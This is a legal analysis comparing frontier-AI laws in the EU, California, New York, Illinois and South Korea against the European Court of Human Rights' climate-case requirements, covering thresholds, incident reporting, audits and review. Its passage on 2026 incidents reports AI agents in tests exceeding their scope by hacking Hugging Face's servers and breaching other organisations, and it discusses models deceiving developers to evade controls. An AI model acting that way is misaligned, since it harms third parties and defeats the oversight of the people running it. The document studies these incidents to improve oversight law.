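But no law prohibited the release, because "Critical" is OpenAI's own category and no statute attaches a consequence to it. SB 53 held OpenAI only to its own framework and to its duty to publish summaries of its risk assessments. The release was lawful in this respect if the restrictions satisfied the framework. Otherwise, OpenAI risked a penalty that was small for a company of its size. OpenAI could also have rewritten the framework before the release.

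The EU had more power to intervene. Under the Code, which OpenAI had signed, the company had to explain to the AI Office in detail why Astra's risks were acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model had taken effect a month earlier, on 2 August. The Commission does not appear to have used that power against Astra by early October. The AI Act let the Commission overrule OpenAI but set no fixed threshold at which it had to consider doing so.

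### May a state leave its steps to companies?

Governments have good reasons for letting developers set thresholds. Developers know their models best, can test them long before release, and can revise a framework in weeks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, Morrison Foerster notes, and its framework duty begins only in January 2028, about eighteen months later. OpenAI went from High to Critical in well under half that time, so a threshold that legislators wrote in 2026 might be obsolete before it applied.

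A government could argue that enforceable company frameworks are its chosen means of controlling AI risk. This defence would rest on the wide margin states have in choosing their means, which the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the case, *Judgment Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), acknowledges.

A state's margin is narrow for "the requisite aims and objectives" (§ 543), but intermediate targets fall somewhere between aims and means. The strictness of a target looks like an aim, because it determines how much danger the public must bear in the meantime, while the technique for meeting it looks like a means. On this division, the state would decide which capabilities call for stronger protection and how strong that protection must be, and companies would choose how to provide it.

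The Code's "Security Goal" illustrates the difference. Each signatory must specify the attackers its defences are meant to withstand, and then choose defences to match. A state could instead set the goal itself, for example by requiring models above a certain capability to be secure against criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services, and let the developer choose the locks, encryption and staff checks.

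Developers' expertise is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to let them decide. Governments routinely use companies' data to set limits for the chemicals and medicines those companies sell. The state also does not have to fix every threshold in a statute. Paragraph 550 addresses the competent authorities in every branch of the state, as Baehr also notes in a commentary on the judgment, so a specialised regulator could set the steps under powers the legislature gave it. Such a regulator can act reasonably quickly. The Commission added the virus that causes COVID-19 to the EU's list of classified pathogens in June 2020, about five months after scientists had identified it. This was easier than judging a new AI model, since virologists already knew closely related viruses.

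Anthropic's explanation is a strong argument against leaving the steps to companies. If a developer cannot keep a burdensome promise while its competitors make none, voluntary thresholds will tend to weaken just when they start to matter. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. A state can remove at least part of this problem by binding every developer in its market. The Court rejected a similar excuse from Switzerland, holding that a state could not escape its responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions or to its own small share of the total (§§ 442–444).

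Officials could also set state thresholds too high, and companies might then treat them as permission to do no more. That is a reason to make the thresholds a minimum and let developers set stricter ones. The state's wide margin in choosing means therefore covers much of what frameworks do, but probably not a company's decision about how much danger is tolerable until the next step.

### Grades for the second requirement

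On the strict reading, all five laws fail this requirement, because no state has set a capability threshold that triggers particular safeguards. The computation thresholds trigger the same duties for a model just above them as for a far larger one, so they do not form a path to the goal.

On the functional reading, the EU and the three American states partly meet the requirement. The Code has most of the content one would want, including tiers, matching safeguards, forecasts and a rule against proceeding, but it is voluntary. The state laws bind developers to their frameworks but require very little in them. A law that made the Code's content compulsory, as California does with frameworks, would come close to "met" if companies also needed a regulator's consent to lower their thresholds.

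| Law | Strict reading | Functional reading | Closest thing to intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Not met | Partly met | Provider's risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts under the voluntary Code |
| California, SB 53 | Not met | Partly met | Developer's thresholds, binding until it changes them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not met | Partly met | Same as California, but described "in detail" |
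| Illinois, SB 315 | Not met | Partly met | Same as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Not met | Not met | General duty to mitigate risks, without thresholds |

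## Third requirement: evidence that the targets are being met

Under the Court's requirement (c), the authorities themselves must provide evidence of whether they have met their targets or are on the way to meeting them. Switzerland could do this fairly easily because, like other industrialised countries, it compiles an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, mostly from statistics on fuel, farming and industry. Experts working under the UN climate treaty review the inventory. Switzerland's own figures showed that it had missed its 2020 target (§ 559).

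The frontier-AI laws require developers to report to the state about their models, but they do not require the state to show anyone that it is keeping the risk down. A similar climate law would make every factory report its emissions but would not oblige the government to add them up. The developers' reports can still provide evidence of whether they keep to their own thresholds. How much evidence they provide depends on what developers must include and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

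### What developers test and file

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's Code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires the most evidence. A signatory must test its model with at least state-of-the-art methods and look for unexpected behaviour. It must also estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, though it may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. By the time the model goes on the market, the signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report with all the relevant test results, the methods used to produce them and its plans for the model over the next six months.

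The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version justifies the release. People could then be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has all the evidence for its safety.

The report has to include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test, so that the Office does not have to rely on the provider's summary. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of including such a run. The Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must add any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but the provider decides which runs those are.

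The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is much looser. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The California State Assembly's committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, so one developer might publish forty pages of results and another a few paragraphs. The Act bans false or misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and this ban will be easier to enforce against a false figure than against a vague description.

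SB 53 is stronger on models that a company uses only internally, which Chapter V of the EU's AI Act may not cover. Large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. But the duty applies only to assessments the developer has made, so a company that seldom assesses its internal models will have little to send.

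New York's duties are largely the same as California's. The reports that South Korean operators send to their ministry can show that they did the work, but not that they kept the risk below any particular level, because Article 32 sets no risk thresholds.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into days, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

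- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger a report. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. It then has 60 days to submit a final report analysing the causes.

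The EU has similar deadlines for providers of high-risk systems. Article 73 of the AI Act governs their incident reports, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The general limit is 15 days, but it is ten days if the system may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Act itself therefore contains exact deadlines for high-risk systems such as CV sorters, once the postponed rules apply, but the deadlines for the most capable models are only in the voluntary Code.

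California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's general limit is 72 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than these numbers. In California, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. A developer has to report a harmless incident only when a model deceives the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Code's duty is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that injure no one. The Code also calls on providers to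 report patterns that may be connected to an incident, such as data on near misses.

### Who checks the developers' evidence

On paper, the EU has the strongest arrangements for checking whether the targets are being met. The AI Office can test a model itself, and the Code requires the provider to have outside evaluators test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

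All this depends on the AI Office having enough specialists to check whether the reports' conclusions are right, not just whether the reports are complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. They praised the Office's staff but thought there were far too few, and supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

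SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in evaluation, but it does not require an outside evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk while empowering government to verify their claims. The part about verification is generous, because the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but has no express power under SB 53 to inspect a developer or test a model. The Attorney General could use general investigative powers. The report accepts that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One of its co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

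Employees can supply some of the missing evidence. SB 53 protects those who report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the Act, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

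Outsiders can also compare a company's public promises with its public documents. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Correct or not, the accusation was possible only because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Comparing promises with documents lets a watchdog notice that a document is missing, but gives it little chance of noticing a wrong test result.

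Illinois addresses this weakness with annual independent audits, which start in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records can see whether a company carried out the tests in its framework and acted on the results. But the audit will be only as demanding as the framework, so a company that promised little can pass easily. The audits are also far enough apart that OpenAI's steps to High and then to Critical in cybersecurity could both have fallen between two of them. And if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client.

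California's auditor registry, with its independence standards, should help with this last problem. But it may not open until a year after Illinois's audit duty begins, and audits in California will remain voluntary. A complete system would need to require audits and regulate auditors in the same jurisdiction.

| Law | Main reporting deadlines | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code; Model Report normally due by release | AI Office can test models; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
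| California, SB 53 | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries of internal-use risk every three months by default | None required; auditor registry due by January 2029, but audits remain voluntary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Compulsory annual audit |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | No number of days for incidents in the article itself | Ministry can investigate suspected breaches |

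### What the state passes on

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, almost any detail about an incident might identify the company, so the annual reports could contain very little.

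New York's new office is also to issue annual reports, as Governor Hochul announced when she signed the original Act in December 2025. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but Chapter V does not require a regular public summary of the incidents providers report.

An annual count of incidents is much weaker evidence than an emissions inventory. Lower emissions mean that a country is closer to its target, whereas a year without reported incidents could mean that developers were careful, that they were lucky or that nothing reached the reporting threshold. To satisfy (c) on the functional reading, a state could publish more useful figures, such as how many models crossed their developers' thresholds, how many of these had the promised safeguards in place and how many the regulator had itself tested.

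### The incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only within the test. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. By 22 July this was public, and Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was calling for mandatory disclosure of such incidents.

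California's reporting rules did not bring the incident to light. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

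Snow's conclusion fits the text of the Act. SB 53 lists both a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control as catastrophic scenarios, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage does not appear to have come near the Act's threshold of $1 billion. One could argue that the incident falls under a separate category, deception of the developer that shows a greater catastrophic risk, which requires no injury. If this incident falls outside that category, the category will rarely be of use. New York's duty had not yet begun, and its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, since its definition of an incident closely follows California's.

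The EU's Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July, counting from 20 July. The Code may not have applied, however, because Chapter V might not cover a model that a company has not placed on the market. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the AI Office received a report. The Commission could not have compelled an answer at the time, because its powers to request information and gain access to models began only on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

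OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was therefore faster than the Code or SB 53 would have required. But the victim had already published its own account, which weakens the disclosure as evidence for relying on goodwill. A less capable victim might not have noticed the intrusion, and then OpenAI might not have traced it. The deadlines would not have helped in that case, because they start only once the developer knows about the incident. A duty to monitor models during training and testing would make earlier discovery more likely.

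OpenAI itself asked for such a duty in August, when it called on California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, pointed out that the company had originally opposed the law. The proposal deals with late discovery, but it would not bring a similar hack to the state's attention unless the legislature also lowered the reporting threshold.

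Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest incident therefore became public at least three months after it happened. This does not mean that Anthropic missed a deadline, since the Code's time limit would have started only when the company became aware of its models' involvement. Whether any authority knew before 30 July does not seem to be public.

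### What the public can read

The duties on public information and participation that the Court sets out separately in § 554 apply more easily to AI than requirement (c) does, because they do not depend on a target. They also predate the climate cases. In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), the Court found that Italy had violated Article 8 because the authorities had not given people living near a chemical factory the information they needed to assess the danger of an accident.

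The duty to inform the public covers the conclusions of relevant studies, and California only partly meets it. Large developers publish their frameworks and risk summaries. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

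However, SB 53 exempts the most revealing documents from the state's public-records law: incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports. The legislature reasoned that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may still share incident and whistleblower reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

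The EU's regulator sees much more than California's, but the public has a weaker right to see anything. Under the Code, providers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send to the AI Office. Anyone living in the EU can request documents from the Commission, which may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This at least allows a decision on each document, while California has excluded whole categories in advance.

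Some secrecy is justified, because an account of how a model got round its safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and companies may be less candid in documents that their competitors and opponents in court will read. Aviation has dealt with the second problem by keeping voluntary reports of near misses confidential while publishing the findings of accident investigations. A similar division would work for AI and would suit the Court's emphasis on conclusions. A government could say that a model had escaped from a test, what harm it did and whether the developer had fixed the fault, without publishing how it escaped.

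The Court also expects authorities to spread information immediately when a threat to health is imminent, so that people can protect themselves (§ 539). SB 53's 24-hour rule gets the information to an authority but does not itself require anyone to warn the people in danger.

### A say for the people at risk

States may largely choose how to take the public's views into account, and the laws probably do enough here for official rules. Providers, civil society and independent experts commented on several drafts of the EU's Code over nine months. South Korea's government published its draft decree for comment in late 2025, and American state agencies must generally invite comments on proposed regulations. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies when it reviews the law's definitions,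 though the list does not mention people who might be harmed.

But the decisions that matter most to those people are in the companies' safety frameworks, and none of the five laws gives outsiders a right to comment before a developer adopts or weakens a threshold. Under the Code, each provider is to describe whether outside actors, including governments, influence its decision to proceed with a model. The Code also lists surveys and community consultations among the ways a provider can gather information about risks. A provider can satisfy both provisions without consulting anyone who bears the risk.

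The wording of § 554 covers a state's own decisions and not those of private companies, but this is a poor answer from a European government that has left the decision about acceptable risk to those companies. The government could meet the objection fairly easily by requiring a developer to publish a proposed threshold and answer comments before relying on it.

### Grades for the third requirement

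All five laws fail requirement (c) on the strict reading, because no state has set a target that it could report on.

On the functional reading, all five partly meet this requirement. Illinois comes closest to "met" because an independent auditor will check the developers every year, but nobody has to show whether the state's rules as a whole are limiting the danger. The EU would come close if the Code's reporting rules were compulsory and the Commission had to publish what it learned from them. California and New York collect less evidence and check less of it. South Korea only just earns "partly met". Its law requires reports to the ministry on risks, but does not require anyone to measure those risks against a limit.

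| Law | Strict reading | Functional reading | Strongest evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Not met | Partly met | Unredacted Model Reports to the AI Office, under the voluntary Code |
| California, SB 53 | Not met | Partly met | Published risk summaries, confidential summaries of internal use and an annual state report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not met | Partly met | Published risk summaries and incident reports within 72 hours |
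| Illinois, SB 315 | Not met | Partly met | Annual independent audits |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Not met | Partly met | Operators' reports to the ministry |

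## Fourth requirement: updating on the best available evidence

Under requirement (d), a state must keep its targets "updated with due diligence, and based on the best available evidence". The European Court of Human Rights made no separate finding on this requirement in the Swiss case, so one has to infer most of its content. Due diligence is a standard of conduct, so a state has to look for new evidence and act on it within a reasonable time, but it is not at fault merely because a target later turns out to be wrong. It may keep a target that the evidence still supports.

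The Court called the science of climate change "constantly developing" (§ 434), which implies that a single review is not enough. It set no interval for reviews, but it said that a state's rules must fit the specific features of the risk (§ 547), so a faster-developing risk should call for more frequent reviews. Reviews are also useless if nobody acts on them, as nobody did with the Swiss government's 2009 report.

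Three parts of the frontier-AI regime can go out of date: the statute, the technical threshold that decides which models it covers, and the developer's safety framework. Only the framework contains anything like a target for risk, but the statute and the threshold determine which developers need a framework and what it must contain.

### How fast the technology moves

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a version of METR's measure that requires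 an 80% success rate. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. That is 2³, or 8-fold, in one year, 2⁶, or 64-fold, in two and 2¹², or about 4,000-fold, in four. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In two years | In four years |
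|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3-fold | 11-fold | 116-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold | about 87,000-fold |

At the middle rate, a model that can do 16-hour tasks would be followed a year later by one that can do 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks. After four years, the task length would be over thirty working years, so the last column should not be read as a forecast.

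The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested was already at or beyond that point. In June it did not consider its figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, robust either. A separate index of benchmark results from the research institute Epoch AI rose by about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026. The index uses a different scale, so it cannot confirm the four-month figure, but it shows no sign that progress has stopped.

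Even at the slowest of the three rates, a review held every four years would assess rules written for very different models. Still, longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger, and a law does not have to change every time task length doubles.

### Reviewing the statutes

The AI Act's yearly review does not cover frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, which reproduces the text from before the Omnibus, the Commission checks each year only whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Reports on supervision and on the AI Office's powers and resources are due by August 2028. The first review of the whole Act, including Chapter V, is due by August 2029, and the next is due four years later. The 2029 deadline falls five years after the Act entered into force, which is enough time for a 33,000-fold increase at the four-month doubling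 rate.

The Commission can act sooner, because the same article requires it to propose amendments whenever necessary, taking account of developments in technology. The EU can also legislate fairly quickly. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it. It added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but did not change the computing threshold for frontier models.

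California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then recommends whether to update the frontier-AI law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition let the Hugging Face hack go unreported.

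The National Law Review infers from the yearly review that the law's scope will probably evolve, but the legislature has to enact any change. An ordinary Californian bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, so a recommendation based on the evidence of late 2026 would normally take at least a year to become law. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. An annual recommendation does not ensure that the law will keep pace, because the legislature is free to ignore it.

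Of the three state laws, New York's can be updated most quickly because its new office can make rules, though these cannot override a figure fixed in the Act. Illinois also sets its thresholds in the statute, and its regulator does not appear to have an express power to change them. The South Korean government can change its threshold by decree without a vote in parliament, but Article 32 does not require it to review the figure at set intervals.

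### The computing threshold as a test case

The computing threshold is the easiest part of these laws to update, because it is a single number. The EU has the best procedure for updating it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and as of 27 July 2026 the text still contained the figure adopted in 2024.

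It is not obvious whether the thresholds should be raised or lowered. One reason to raise them is that developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the EU's threshold. One reason to lower them is that developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of performance. In a 2024 study, researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors estimated that the amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold would still cover such a model, but the American and Korean ones would not.

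Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. California's department is to recommend definitions that cover models and developers "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold over time. Article 51 refers both to the state of the art and to better algorithms, so it could support raising or lowering it. Requirement (d) fits a threshold tied to danger better than one tied to the frontier, because the Court's climate targets exist to prevent harm. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Governments might still raise the threshold if defences had improved, for instance if every laboratory that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, but they would need evidence of that.

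The EU depends less on setting the threshold accurately because the Commission can designate individual models below it. Under Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission can also update the designation criteria by delegated act. The American states have no equivalent. South Korea's ministry can set extra criteria, but these only narrow the class.

A direct measure of capability would fit the danger better than computation does, but a developer can only test a model's capabilities after at least some training. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify, and both criteria favour computation. The federal and international standards that the department must also weigh, as McGuireWoods (2025) notes, mostly use it too. Verification is still a problem because developers report their own computation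 use. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from several civil-society groups calling on the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the regulator. The European Commission has appointed 60 of them, mostly academics, for renewable two-year terms. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. An alert can therefore lead to the safety duties applying to a model that falls below the computing threshold. It cannot change the threshold, though the panel can advise on how to classify models.

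*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes when the panel is full. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand measures or close the alert. The Office can ask for additional information before the two weeks start. If the panel wants information from a company, a third of its members must support the request, and the Office can refuse requests it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

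Two weeks is very fast for a regulator. But the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*) describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, whereas Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The rules on pay could also discourage alerts, because members receive a fee for tasks that the AI Office requests but apparently nothing for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

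The panel first met before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control, self-improving AI systems and the difficulty of monitoring models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their recent incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the meeting on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first projects. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no alert.

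Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI and cited the panel's advice. The panel does have expertise, since its members include several of the best-known researchers on AI risk. Uuk reports that the AI Office also tracks capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But neither the panel's advice nor the Office's findings oblige the Commission to change anything by a given date.

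### Reviewing the developers' frameworks

Developers revise their frameworks much more often than legislators revise statutes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework has become inadequate. It must normally update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months. At the four-month doubling rate, task lengths would grow almost threefold in that time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least annually and to describe what would trigger an update. New York and Illinois have modelled their framework duties on California's.

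Yearly reviews, such as Illinois's audits, could miss a change as fast as OpenAI's move from High to Critical in cybersecurity. The Code's trigger for an earlier reassessment is therefore more useful than its deadline.

But frequent revision does not guarantee improvement. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it justified the change partly by what its competitors were doing. That may be a good commercial reason, but it is not evidence that the risk had fallen. Under requirement (d), a state that loosened a target would need evidence about the danger, whereas SB 53 allows any published justification that does not break its ban on misleading statements.

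Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty becomes more demanding as testing improves, without any amendment. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved a similar technique in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. The statute required precautions in line with the state of science and technology, and the court held that this open wording helped to protect fundamental rights as knowledge advanced.

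In the German case, a public authority applied the wording before it licensed a reactor, whereas under the AI Act the provider applies it first and the AI Office may disagree later. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk builds scientific uncertainty into the law and leaves key decisions about its content to private actors. His criticism also applies to updating. An open-ended standard is easy to keep current, but the companies will largely decide what "current" means unless the regulator has the staff to challenge them.

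### Looking for an IPCC of AI

The Court gave particular weight to the IPCC's reports because the IPCC is an intergovernmental body of independent experts with a rigorous method for selecting studies, reviewing drafts and correcting errors (§ 429). Switzerland had not disputed the IPCC's findings (§ 432). A court applying requirement (d) to AI would look for a similar source of evidence.

The International AI Safety Report is the most established candidate. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a team of about 100 experts who review the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards without recommending policies. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. At a discussion that month, covered by Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio singled out the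 rapid rise of autonomous agents as a change since the first edition. The team had already published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. By comparison, the IPCC takes five to nine years to complete a full assessment.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the IPCC in form. It has 40 members from every region, and Bengio co-chairs it. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Requirement (d) allows for this, since the "best available" evidence need not be conclusive.

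National institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test new models themselves, sometimes before release, which neither of these bodies does. Their results are therefore more current, but the institutes depend on access that developers often grant voluntarily, and another country's court might give their results less weight than an international assessment.

None of the five laws obliges a government to follow any of these bodies. The EU comes closest, because the AI Office must at least decide what to do with an alert from its own panel. California's department has to consider the scientific literature and widely accepted international standards, but is not required to consider any particular report.

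Frontier-AI laws do not fail this requirement merely because they don't oblige governments to follow scientists' advice. Climate law does not generally make the IPCC's findings binding either, and elected politicians have good reasons to keep the final decision. As a compromise, the United Kingdom's Climate Change Act has an independent committee recommend the level of each carbon budget and requires the government to publish its reasons if it sets a different one. A frontier-AI law could likewise require a government to publish its reasons for rejecting scientific advice to change a threshold. A court could then examine those reasons when deciding whether the state had acted with due diligence.

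Even with such a duty, AI evidence would leave more questions open than climate evidence does. The International AI Safety Report describes substantial disagreements among experts, so a government could cite it in support of quite different policies. A government would find it harder to defend ignoring a finding on which the experts agreed, or letting years pass without checking the evidence.

### Grades for the fourth requirement

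On the strict reading, all five laws fail requirement (d), because no state has set a risk target that it could update. Computing thresholds only determine which models a law covers.

On the functional reading, the EU partly meets the requirement and comes closest to fully meeting it. The Commission has a duty to update the threshold, a panel that can alert it and a quick procedure for responding. However, the rules on reassessing frameworks are only in the voluntary Code, and the Commission decides for itself when the threshold needs to change. The three American states also partly meet the requirement, since developers must keep their frameworks under review. South Korea's government has the power to update its threshold but no duty to check whether it should, and developers there need not set risk thresholds, so they may have none to revise.

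| Law | Strict reading | Functional reading | Who can change the computing threshold | Regular reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Not met | Partly met | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Whole Act by August 2029, then every four years; frameworks at least yearly under the Code |
| California, SB 53 | Not met | Partly met | Legislature | State recommendations yearly from 2027; frameworks at least yearly |
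| New York, RAISE Act | Not met | Partly met | Legislature; regulator can add reporting duties | Frameworks, as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not met | Partly met | Legislature | Frameworks, as in California; yearly audit from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Not met | Not met | Government, by decree | No interval in Article 32 |

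## Fifth requirement: acting in good time and consistently

Requirement (e), that the authorities act in good time, appropriately and consistently, covers both making the law and applying it. A state can therefore fail it by passing a good law too late or by not enforcing one it passed on time.

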